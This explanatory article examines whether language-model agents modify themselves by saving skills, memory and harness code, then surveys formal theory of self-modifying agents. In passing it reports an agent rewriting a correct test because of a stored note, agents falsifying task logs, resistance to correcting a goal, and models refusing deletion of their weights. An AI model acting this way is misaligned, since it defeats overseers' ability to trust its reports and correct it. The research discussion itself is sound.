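# Do language models change their own behaviour when they write code for their own later use?

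## What changes when a language model writes code it will use later

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting which words are likely to follow. Source code is also text, so these models can write software, and developers have connected them to tools that run the code and return the result. Much of this software is code for users. It goes to other people, for example as part of a shop's website or a company's payroll system, and the model has nothing more to do with it. Code for own use is any code or instructions that a model writes and that the same agent later loads, runs or reads. For example, a model may write a small function to handle an awkward file format, save it, and load it again the next week when another such file turns up.

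The question of whether a program changes itself by writing code it will use later predates language models. In 1947, Alan Turing spoke of "letting the machine alter its own instructions" so that it could learn from experience. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with this quotation. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them from 2026. They object that words like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used both for a model that corrects its draft and for an agent that rewrites its own program. Telling such cases apart requires a few distinct terms.

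### The parts of an agent

What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary use does not change the weights. Researchers call a model frozen when its weights stay the same, and most models in everyday use are frozen. A frozen model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can draw only on its weights and its context. The context is the text it receives when it acts, including instructions, files and tool results.

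A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, the tools, the memory files and the program that runs the loop. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. An especially important part of the harness here is the skill, a stored procedure, usually written instructions with some scripts, that an agent can load for later tasks.

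Judging whether a change is an improvement also requires an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because a change can be better only by some evaluator's standard. A skill that raises the score on one test suite is an improvement by that suite's standard but may be a step backwards by another.

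### The same model with a different harness

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write an agent at step *t* as a pair:

$$A_t = (f, H_t)$$

Here *f* is the model and $H_t$ is the harness after step *t*. The model has no subscript because it is frozen, so whatever changes over time changes in *H*. The agent first works through a batch of tasks. A second role, which they call the evolver and which a language model usually fills, reads the record of that work, $D_t$, together with the old harness. It then proposes a change, $\Delta H_t$, and the system commits it:

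$$\Delta H_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_t = \mathrm{Apply}(H_{t-1}, \Delta H_t)$$

The updated agent then receives the next batch of tasks. In the experiments, the evolver could edit skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memory files, but it could not edit the tools or the evaluation files.

The old agent and the new one can answer the same request differently because the harness gives the same model different text. One of the tasks that Lin and colleagues examined requires a program that processes a log of job events. With no stored skill, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 left out a filter for the events that mark a job as finished, and it scored 0.67. With a skill in its context that spelled out five steps, including that filter, the same model scored 1.0. Opus had written one version of the skill, and Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, had written another that worked equally well.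 The notation $\Delta H_t$ doesn't specify who wrote the change, because the effect is the same whoever wrote it, but only the version Opus wrote is code for its own use.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) gives a plainer case, in which Claude Opus 5.5 keeps a list of notes between simulated days while its weights stay fixed. One user has only about 15 minutes at a time. Without memory, the model answers a request with one long plan, but once it has noted the time limit, it splits the work into short parts with clear stopping points.

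A model's output varies from run to run even when nothing has changed, so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it proves little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A new harness changes how often each kind of answer comes up. *Can an LLM dream?* allows for the variation between runs by keeping a fact in the test only if the model, with an empty memory, acted on it in fewer than 20% of attempts.

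A change to the harness can also have no effect at all. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for the output of an agent with a memory:

$$y_t \sim f_\theta\big(\phi(o_t, s_t) \oplus \psi(M_t; q_t)\big)$$

The weights are $\theta$. The first term inside the brackets holds what the agent observes now and the state it is in. The second, $\psi$, is whatever a query $q_t$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$, and the sign between them joins the two into one context. Memory reaches the output only through $\psi$, so if the search returns nothing, the agent acts as though it had stored nothing. Lin and colleagues saw a version of this with a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, which identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger action. The software rejected the action as malformed, so the agent worked without the skill even though *H* contained it.

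### Where written code ends up

The code a model writes can land in five places, listed here roughly by how long the effect lasts.

1. A scratch script runs once, inside one task. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a guide to agents that reach outside tools by writing code, has the example of a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows. The agent writes a few lines that filter it and then sees five rows. The script shapes the context for the rest of that task and has no role afterwards.

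2. A stored tool or skill outlives the task. The same guide describes how an agent can save working code as a reusable function and add a file named SKILL.md, which turns the function into a skill that models can find and use. The files stay until someone deletes them, though they act only when the agent loads them. Anthropic describes this as the agent "evolving the scaffolding" it needs, scaffolding being another word for harness.

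3. An edit to the main prompt or to the loop program touches every task the agent takes on. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) a single frozen model rewrites the harness for a family of tasks and also rewrites the procedure that does the rewriting, inside an outer layer that stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents around a frozen model, belongs here too.

4. Training code can shape a successor, meaning a later model that an earlier one helped to build. The code stops running when training ends, but its effect remains in the weights of the new model. The first agent is still $(f, H)$, and a different *f* now exists beside it. If each improved system is also better at producing the next, the process is recursive self-improvement.

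5. Code can write to the model's own weights, as Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters do. The *f* in the notation then needs a subscript of its own, and the agent becomes $(f_t, H_t)$.

Some systems fall between these places. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and settings, and an ordinary training step then changes its weights. The model chooses what goes into the training but does not write the new weights directly.

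The order is also less strict than a numbered list suggests. A skill file and a prompt file last equally long on disk, but the agent always loads the prompt file and may not load the skill file. Changes to weights do not always outlast changes to files. Chen and colleagues rank the ways a system can improve during use from least to most persistent. They put changes to the harness last because these accumulate indefinitely. Test-time training, which adjusts the weights while the model is in use, comes earlier because its updates persist only for a session.

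### Three readings of "changing itself"

People who say that a model has changed itself may mean quite different things, and a saved script is where their meanings come apart.

On the strictest reading, only a change to the weights counts as self-modification. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) give the best argument for this reading in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They distinguish changing a model's weights from changing its context, though both alter what the model produces. They compare an agent with thousands of stored notes to a person who has written a lesson in a diary but not absorbed it, and so can use it only when the situation reminds them to look. The comparison holds, in their view, because the agent starts every session from the same weights ($\theta_t = \theta_0$). Their test is to withhold the notes, and they conclude that any ability that disappears was never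 the model's own.

They add a mathematical argument about how far stored examples can carry a frozen model. Take *k* basic concepts and all $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs of them, and suppose the task is to combine the two concepts in a pair correctly. An agent that looks up examples gets the *n* pairs it has stored right. On the others the frozen model must manage alone, and it succeeds at most a share $\bar\alpha$ of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

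$$\frac{n}{N} + \Big(1 - \frac{n}{N}\Big)\bar\alpha$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unseen pairs right, it needs at least 3,960 stored examples to reach 90% accuracy. A learner that learns the rule for combining concepts in its weights may need far fewer, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many pairs exist.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap closes wherever the frozen model can work out the rule from its context, and that they ran no matched experiment on a frontier model. The theorem also applies less to scripts than to stored examples, since a script can contain the rule itself, and they grant that a program can generalise perfectly while it is in the context. For scripts, the narrow reading therefore depends on the diary. It does not need Fan and colleagues' stronger contrast, that a prompt or a harness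 "is gone once the task ends". A saved skill remains after the task, but it is still separate from the model. On the narrow reading, that is enough to say that the agent has made a tool and left *f* unchanged, and that deleting the file would restore the earlier agent.

The wider reading counts any lasting change to the whole agent, including the harness, because nobody ever deals with *f* alone. The pair $(f, H)$ books the flight or edits the repository, and engineers who test an agent are, in Anthropic's words, testing "the harness and the model working together". Van Duijn and colleagues connect this to a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook should count as part of a person's thinking if the person reliably consults it and it does for them what memory does for others. On this comparison, the external storage in a harness is much like the notebook.

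The diary and the notebook are nearly the same object, but the two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about it. Much of the difference depends on the word "reliably". A skill that the agent may not find resembles the diary, while a prompt that the harness loads at the start of every task is closer to the notebook, because the agent always has it. So the notebook argument is strongest for the third place in the list above and weaker for the second.

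Researchers tend to use "self-modification" in the wide sense. Chen and colleagues call harness self-modification the most concrete form of "the agent rewrites itself", because an agent can open and edit the harness files. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* uses the term "self-modification" for a system whose model is frozen throughout. Even *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about agents that edit their weights, counts earlier systems as self-improving although they have mostly "rewritten what surrounds the model". In this sense, a saved script is self-modification as soon as it enters the harness, because $H_t$ now differs from $H_{t-1}$, even if the agent never opens the file. Some will think this definition is too broad.

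A third reading ignores where the change is stored and looks at whether later decisions differ. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a system with a frozen model and a growing library of skills, has a formula that suits it:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The left side is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*. On the right, $\mu$ is the probability that the agent retrieves skill *c*, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model takes action *a* once it has that skill. The policy changes whenever the library $M_t$ does, even though $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ stays fixed.

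There is also a result from inside the network that makes the line between weights and context look less firm. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. In it, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network whose first set of weights is a matrix *W*. Let *a* be the output of the attention layer for some word when a stretch of context is missing, and $a + \delta$ its output when that stretch is present. Dherin and colleagues proved that the block gives exactly the same result if one leaves the stretch out and adds to *W* the matrix

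$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, so $(W + \Delta W)a = W(a + \delta)$. Text in the context therefore has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to more realistic blocks, and checks it on simple regression tasks.

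The equivalence has limits. The computer never carries out this edit, as Dherin and colleagues stress, and the matrix is different for each word the model processes. Xu and colleagues respond to earlier results of this kind by saying that the implicit update vanishes with the text that caused it. That is correct for a single conversation, but a harness that loads the same file every morning brings the text back, and someone who only watches what the agent does may see no difference between that and a permanent edit.

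The effect of a saved script depends on the script. One that the agent never loads changes nothing, and one that only saves the agent from writing the same function again changes its speed and cost, but hardly its decisions. The skill with the missing filter did change what the agent did. So did a stored note in *The Memory Trap* (2026), which led an agent to rewrite a correct test. Without the note, the same model left the test alone and reported the bug. Harmful change that nobody intended and that comes from what an agent stored or built for itself is called misevolution. This reading is also imprecise, because a scratch script affects the decisions that follow it within the same task, so someone has to decide how much later "later" is. It does make the change measurable, by running the agent many times with the file in place and many times without it.

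## How this differs from writing code for users

The same script can be code for a user or code for the model's own use, depending only on where it goes. Suppose someone asks a model to clean up a folder of downloads, and the model writes a short script that deletes every file whose name ends in "(1)", the ending browsers add when a person downloads the same file twice. This usually removes duplicates, but in 5% of folders the owner has already deleted the original, and the "(1)" file is the only copy left.

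If the model hands the script to the user, who runs it once, the expected number of failures is 0.05. If an agent saves the script as a tool and uses it on 200 folders, the expected number is

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10$$

All ten failures have the same cause. If the folders are independent, the chance of getting through all 200 without a failure is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500.

The ten failures come from running the script 200 times, so 200 users who each ran it once would also see about ten in total. Saving a script also doesn't produce more failures on average than writing a new one each time. Suppose the model makes this mistake in one of every ten scripts. If it writes 200 new scripts, the expected number of failures is $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1$. If it reuses the first script it writes, there is a 10% chance that the script is flawed and fails about ten times, so the average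 is again 1. Saving the script does bunch the failures together, which can be an advantage because one careful review covers all 200 runs and one repair fixes the problem.

The number of failures then depends on whether anyone reports them. On average, the first failure comes at the 20th folder. If the owner complains and the agent repairs the script, there is only one failure. If people report half of the failures, there are about two, and if nobody ever reports the flaw, there are ten.

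### Five points of comparison

| | Script handed to a user | Script stored as the agent's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The user, who picks the folder | The agent, which picks both the folder and the tool |
| Who reviews it | The user, a colleague or nobody | The agent as it writes, and a person if someone looks at the file |
| Who notices errors | The owner of the files | The agent if the output shows them, otherwise the owner, later |
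| What counts as success | The user has the folder they wanted | The agent can go on with its task |
| Does the result affect the writer's next decisions? | Only if the user comes back and reports it | Yes, whenever the agent loads the tool |

Code that a model writes for users and code that it writes for itself differ only by degree in who runs it and who reviews it. A company may schedule a user's script to run every night with nobody watching, and a careful developer may inspect every tool that an agent saves. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, argues that a skill is ordinary software that developers can keep under version control, and that the scripts inside it can have ordinary tests. How much review a skill gets depends a lot on where it is saved. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill can be saved in a project's shared repository, where colleagues will come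 across it, or in a personal folder outside the project, where they probably won't.

The difference in noticing errors is also a matter of degree, but an agent can easily miss errors in a tool it has stored. As Destefanis explains, an agent normally runs a script without reading it, so only the output enters the context and the agent doesn't see the faulty line again. The output may be "38 duplicates removed" even if the script deleted a file that wasn't a duplicate, whereas the folder's owner may open it and notice that a file is missing.

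The standard of success can shift too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, define a skill as four parts:

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

*C* is the condition for applying the skill, $\pi$ is the procedure, *T* is the test for whether the procedure has finished, and *R* is the interface an agent uses to call it. For the cleaning tool, *T* might be that no remaining file name ends in "(1)". Every folder passes this test after the script has run, including folders where the script deleted the only copy of a file. A user would check whether the files they need are still there. A developer can build that check into a stored tool too, so this is again a difference of degree. The difference becomes large when the agent writes both the tool and the test.

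The last row of the table shows a difference in kind. When the model gives the script to a user and keeps nothing, its harness doesn't change ($H_t = H_{t-1}$), and it will approach the next folder as if it had never written the script. Saving the script as a tool changes $H$. The effect on the model's later behaviour may be small, but it doesn't depend on a user bringing the script back. It can also influence decisions that the script doesn't make itself. For example, an agent that has a cleaning tool may clean a folder that it would otherwise have asked about.

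### How a description brings a tool back

A person can open a script before deciding whether to use it, but an agent usually chooses a stored tool by its description alone. At the start of a session, the model sees only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. It reads the full instructions once it judges that a task matches. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 skill files, calls the description the primary routing mechanism and gives its maximum length as 1,024 characters.

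If the agent describes its tool as "Cleans up folders", the description could match any request about a mess, including one about a folder of photographs in which "(1)" marks a different picture. If the flaw matters in 20% of photo folders, and the agent uses the tool on 100 photo folders and 100 download folders, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 25. A narrower description of the same script, such as "Deletes second copies from a browser's download folder", would keep the tool away from most of the photographs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no mechanism checks whether a skill's instructions stay within its description, so a careless description can last as long as the tool does.

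The wording of a tool's description can also attract an agent when the tool is no better than the alternative. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did exactly the same thing. They added to one description that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%, with the order of the tools balanced. The models are old, and they did not write the descriptions for their own use. Still, an agent that praises its own tool in the description may bias its later choices towards that tool without any evidence that it is good.

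Whether a model opens a tool also depends on the descriptions of the other tools available. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three models 82 tasks with the skills each task needed, then added irrelevant skills. The models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when no irrelevant ones were added, but only 27.4% when 1,000 were added. In about half of the runs with 1,000 added, they opened no skill at all. When their only job was to choose skills from the full list, the same models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. On ten of the tasks, blanking only the descriptions of the irrelevant skills raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.3% to 63.3%, so the length of the list was not the main problem.

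If the cleaning tool followed these averages, an agent with 200 suitable occasions to use it would do so about 147 times in a small library, with seven failures, but only 55 times in a crowded one, with three failures. An agent can therefore change how often it uses an old tool by saving new ones. This change may not show up in success rates. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

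The description has no such role when someone calls a skill by name, or when the harness loads an instruction file every time.

### Mixed cases

A coding agent's work for a user often stays where the agent will read it again. Suppose the cleaning script goes into the user's repository with a comment saying that files ending in "(1)" are always duplicates. Three months later, the user asks for a backup program. The agent reads the old script and, because of the comment, leaves those files out of the backup. The weights *f* have not changed. Strictly speaking, *H* has not changed either, because the comment reached the agent as part of the task and not from its harness. The comment became code for the agent's own use only when the agent read it.

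An instruction file in the same repository does change *H* if the harness loads it at the start of each session. It changes *H* for every agent that works there with such a harness, including those of the user's colleagues. Destefanis mentions AGENTS.md, a convention for such files that several tools share, so the change may also reach agents running on another company's model.

A user may also ask for an agent that runs on the same model, such as a customer-service bot with its own prompts and tools. The agent that writes the bot remains $(f, H)$, and the bot is a second agent, $(f, H')$. Models rarely treat such an agent as themselves. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked five models whether another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences was them. Before any special training, fewer than 1% of answers were yes. But because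 the two agents share *f*, the bot may make the same assumption about "(1)" when it cleans a folder, although no file has passed between them. If the first agent can call the bot as a helper, the bot becomes part of *H*.

A throwaway script changes neither *H* nor *f*, even when the agent writes it for its own use. It runs once, so the expected number of failures is 0.05, the same as for the user. But the agent's next decisions within the task depend on the result. If the script moves files to the recycle bin and reports that it removed 38 duplicates, the agent may then empty the bin, which makes any mistake permanent.

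Published code can change a later *f*. If the user puts the script online and a developer trains a new model on it, the script may slightly change that model's weights, and so affect everyone who uses the model. The agent that wrote the script does not change. One script among a vast number of files will hardly matter, but a habit that a popular model repeats in thousands of published scripts might. Publication can also change other people's agents much sooner, because anyone can install a published skill the same day, which changes *H* for their agent. Liu and colleagues cite a count of public skills that rose from 2,179 on January 16, 2026 to 40,285 on February 5.

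### People also make tools for themselves

An obvious objection to calling any of this self-modification, even in the wide sense that includes the harness, is that people make tools for their own use and nobody says they have modified themselves. A carpenter who builds a guide for cutting table legs is still the same carpenter. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar parallel, comparing agents' memories and skills to writing and printing, which also moved mental work into lasting objects outside the head.

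Unlike the carpenter, a frozen model does not remember its work. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. Anything the agent carries over has to come from stored files, so changing those files changes the only part of the agent that keeps a record of its past work.

This reply is stronger when the file is a note than when it is a tool. The model can replace a deleted cleaning script in a minute, because the ability to write it is in the weights. But if someone deletes a note that one user's accounts folder holds the only copies of certain invoices, the model can't work that out again from its weights.

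Depending on something also doesn't make it part of you. Night-shift nurses depend on notes from the day shift, and those notes change how the ward treats its patients without changing what the nurses learned in training. The model is like the nurses, and the agent is like the ward. The carpenter objection is right that *f* stays the same, but the wide sense of self-modification concerns the pair $(f, H)$.

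The objection also assumes that a person's tools always remain outside the person. Clark and Chalmers deny this in *The Extended Mind*. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that Otto is "best regarded as an extended system". On this view, he changes himself a little every time he writes in the notebook. Clark (2025) wrote in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that building hybrid thinking systems is part of our basic nature.

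Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every tool. They name four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is there because he accepted it in the past.

The cleaning tool does badly on regular use, at least in a crowded library, where Liu and colleagues found that agents left most of the relevant skills unopened. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats regular use as essential. It describes a model with an indexed file system as "a different cognitive system", but only if the model consults the files instead of relying on what it already knows. Even an instruction file that the harness always loads differs from Otto's notebook, because Otto chooses to open the notebook and the model doesn't choose to load the file. Otto's notebook is both always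 available and opened by choice, while an agent's files are usually only one or the other.

Easy access is less of a problem. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) uses speed to separate working memory from external tools. A store inside the agent's own process, which responds in about 100 microseconds, can count as working memory if the loop reads from it, but one that takes about 110 milliseconds over a network remains an external tool. Clark and Chalmers would probably find this too strict. They imagine a woman, Lucy, whose connection to her own biological memory is slow, and conclude that she still has the beliefs stored there.

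The cleaning tool clearly meets the condition of automatic acceptance, since the agent runs the script without reading it, but this is also why the flaw survives. The condition may not be necessary, however. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes an imaginary man, Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always correct. It would be odd to say that these memories aren't his.

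Past acceptance is the only one of the four features that depends on who wrote the code, because the agent has already accepted a tool that it wrote and checked, but not a skill that someone else installed. However, Clark and Chalmers are least sure about this feature, and without it their argument applies equally to both.

Another way to test the reply is to ask what a language model's "self" is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. This supports the reply for notes that belong to such a thread, but less clearly for a cleaning script that many conversations share.

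In an experiment on this question, Hao and Ho trained models on short dialogues that defined "I" in different ways but contained nothing about what the model should want. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Another set of dialogues defined the self as the weights "together with the tools, access and memory you act through". Under that definition, changing the weights creates a different individual, but an agent that loses a tool is diminished and remains the same individual. By the same logic, saving the cleaning script would enlarge the agent without making it a different one. This is a reasonable middle position between the objection and the reply.

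The models' answers don't show that this is the right definition. Models trained on it chose their tools as one of three things to carry into a new deployment in 74% of answers, compared with 81% for untrained models. The untrained models also disagreed about memory, since one always rejected a proposal to end it and another never did. The models made all these choices in invented scenarios, where they had no tools and could not act. Since 1,200 short dialogues were enough to change a model's view of what it is, asking the model won't settle whether a saved script is part of it.

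## What formal theory says about agents that can modify themselves

Long before language models could save their own tools, researchers asked whether a rational agent would want to rewrite itself. They studied idealised agents that have a known goal and always choose the action they expect to serve it best. A utility function represents the goal by scoring every possible course of events.

The best-known informal argument, from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), is that an agent that can modify itself will want better algorithms, because these help it for the rest of its existence. It will also want to protect its goal, because a changed goal would harm it for just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by the agent's present goal, that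 change would be a disaster, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

### An action with two parts

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some agents. Normally, a formal agent acts on the world, observes the result and acts again. Everitt and colleagues gave each action a second part:

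$$a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\check a_t$ is the action the agent takes in the world, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that does not modify itself picks $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$. In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, which determines its later policy. The agent can make any such change at any step, so it has far more freedom than a real agent would.

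What the agent chooses depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

$$Q^{\mathrm{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}\Big], \quad Q^{\mathrm{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big], \quad Q^{\mathrm{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}$ is what the agent expects if it assumes its present policy will keep making all the choices. $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}$ is what it expects if it accounts for a new policy taking over.

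- The hedonistic agent ($Q^{\mathrm{he}}$) scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent ($Q^{\mathrm{ig}}$) scores the future by its current utility function, but doesn't expect a rewrite to affect what it does.
- The realistic agent ($Q^{\mathrm{re}}$) also uses its current utility function, and it does expect the rewrite to affect what it does.

### An agent that can decide to be satisfied

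Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for each task it finishes and 0 for each task it fails. It finishes 80% of its tasks, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If nothing changes, its future is worth

$$0.8 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

Now the agent can rewrite its goal to "always satisfied", which gives a utility of 1 whatever happens. If it does, it would still attempt the current task, because the new goal guides its choices only from the next step. Suppose it then stops working, because doing nothing satisfies the new goal as well as anything else.

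| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Refuses |

Any agent that rewrites itself scores 0.8 by its original goal. The hedonistic agent rewrites itself because it counts how well it will do by the new goal. The ignorant agent expects to keep finishing tasks whether or not it rewrites itself, so it has no reason to refuse.

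Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1, since this achieves the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify it have equal value, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy $\pi_1$ will adopt only policies that act equally well by its original utility function:

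$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

This holds for every history *h* that the agent actually goes through. A later policy may still contain bad behaviour for situations the agent should never reach. The agent can also make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that leads to the same actions with less computation.

The result for realistic agents applies only to an agent that starts with an optimal policy, but an agent that saves a new tool usually has something to improve. Even a realistic agent can judge a change only by what it believes the change will do, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose the agent in the example believes that a new procedure will let it finish 90% of tasks from the next step on. It values the change at $0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.9$ and accepts. If the procedure in fact finishes only 60%, the agent gets 6.2.

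The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with evidence. If the original goal is to have as many tasks as possible marked "finished" in a log, a realistic agent that can make the log show every later task as finished expects $0.8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.8$ without changing its utility function. Omohundro describes a chess robot that wants a high number in its register of wins and raises the number directly. He suggests stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, which is easy enough for chess but much harder for most tasks people give to agents.

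Protecting the original goal is good only if the goal was right. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent meant to learn its goal over time has a reason to stop learning.

### Requiring an improvement, or a proof

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had already proved, under stricter assumptions, that a self-modifying agent would keep its policy. His agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps the policy if the alternative is only equally good. Everitt and colleagues point out that with this rule the result holds even for ignorant agents. The ignorant agent in the example would keep its goal because it values both options at 8, although it still wouldn't understand what the rewrite would do. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem for realistic agents doesn't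 need the rule.

Hibbard also assumes that the environment can't read or change the agent's program. This matters because Omohundro describes an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, where an agent benefits from changing its goal. The agent adds a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when punishing them leaves it worse off, and shows this desire to others to deter them. This works only if others can inspect the agent's goals. Language-model agents often keep their instructions in files that other people and programs can open, so the exception may be less unusual for them than for Hibbard's agent.

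The Gödel machine has a much stricter rule for accepting changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem-solving method and a program that searches for proofs. Every proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. The search looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof search itself.

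If the machine leaves its code as it is, it may still find a better rewrite later. A proof that changing now is better has to account for that chance, so it also shows that the machine shouldn't wait for another option. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one, and "always satisfied" would fail this test in the example.

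To save the script from the previous section that deletes files ending in "(1)", the machine would first have to prove that the script is worth using and that saving it is better than looking for a safer one. If cleaning a folder is worth 1 and losing the only copy of a file is worth $-c$, a failure rate of 5% makes the expected value of each use $1 - 0.05c$, so the script is worth using only if *c* is below 20. The proof would need axioms that imply both the failure rate and the value of *c*, and nobody has such axioms for other people's folders.

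Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore any change it can't prove would help, including many that would work. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of one part of the search is worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring proof.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Requiring proof causes a further problem when an agent wants to build a successor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It designs a more capable agent that follows the same rule, also using *T*. Before switching it on, the first agent wants a proof that any action its successor proves safe really is safe.

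Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to prove that it can trust a successor that uses the same formal system. The theorem applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system proves "if *P* has a proof in this system, then *P* is true", it also proves *P*. Let *P* be the statement that some particular action is safe. The first agent cannot prove that its successor's proof of *P* would be trustworthy unless it can already prove *P* itself. The first agent would have to check every future action in advance, so there would be little point in having a more capable successor. A successor that used a weaker system would avoid the problem, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

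LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" when its successors keep its important properties, as a tile repeats across a floor. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), one agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other when given the chance. Demski and colleagues point out, following Stuart Armstrong, that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

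Demski and colleagues prove some first results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned its situation. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once and never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the world rewards only its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every later choice, so the agent has no later self to trust.

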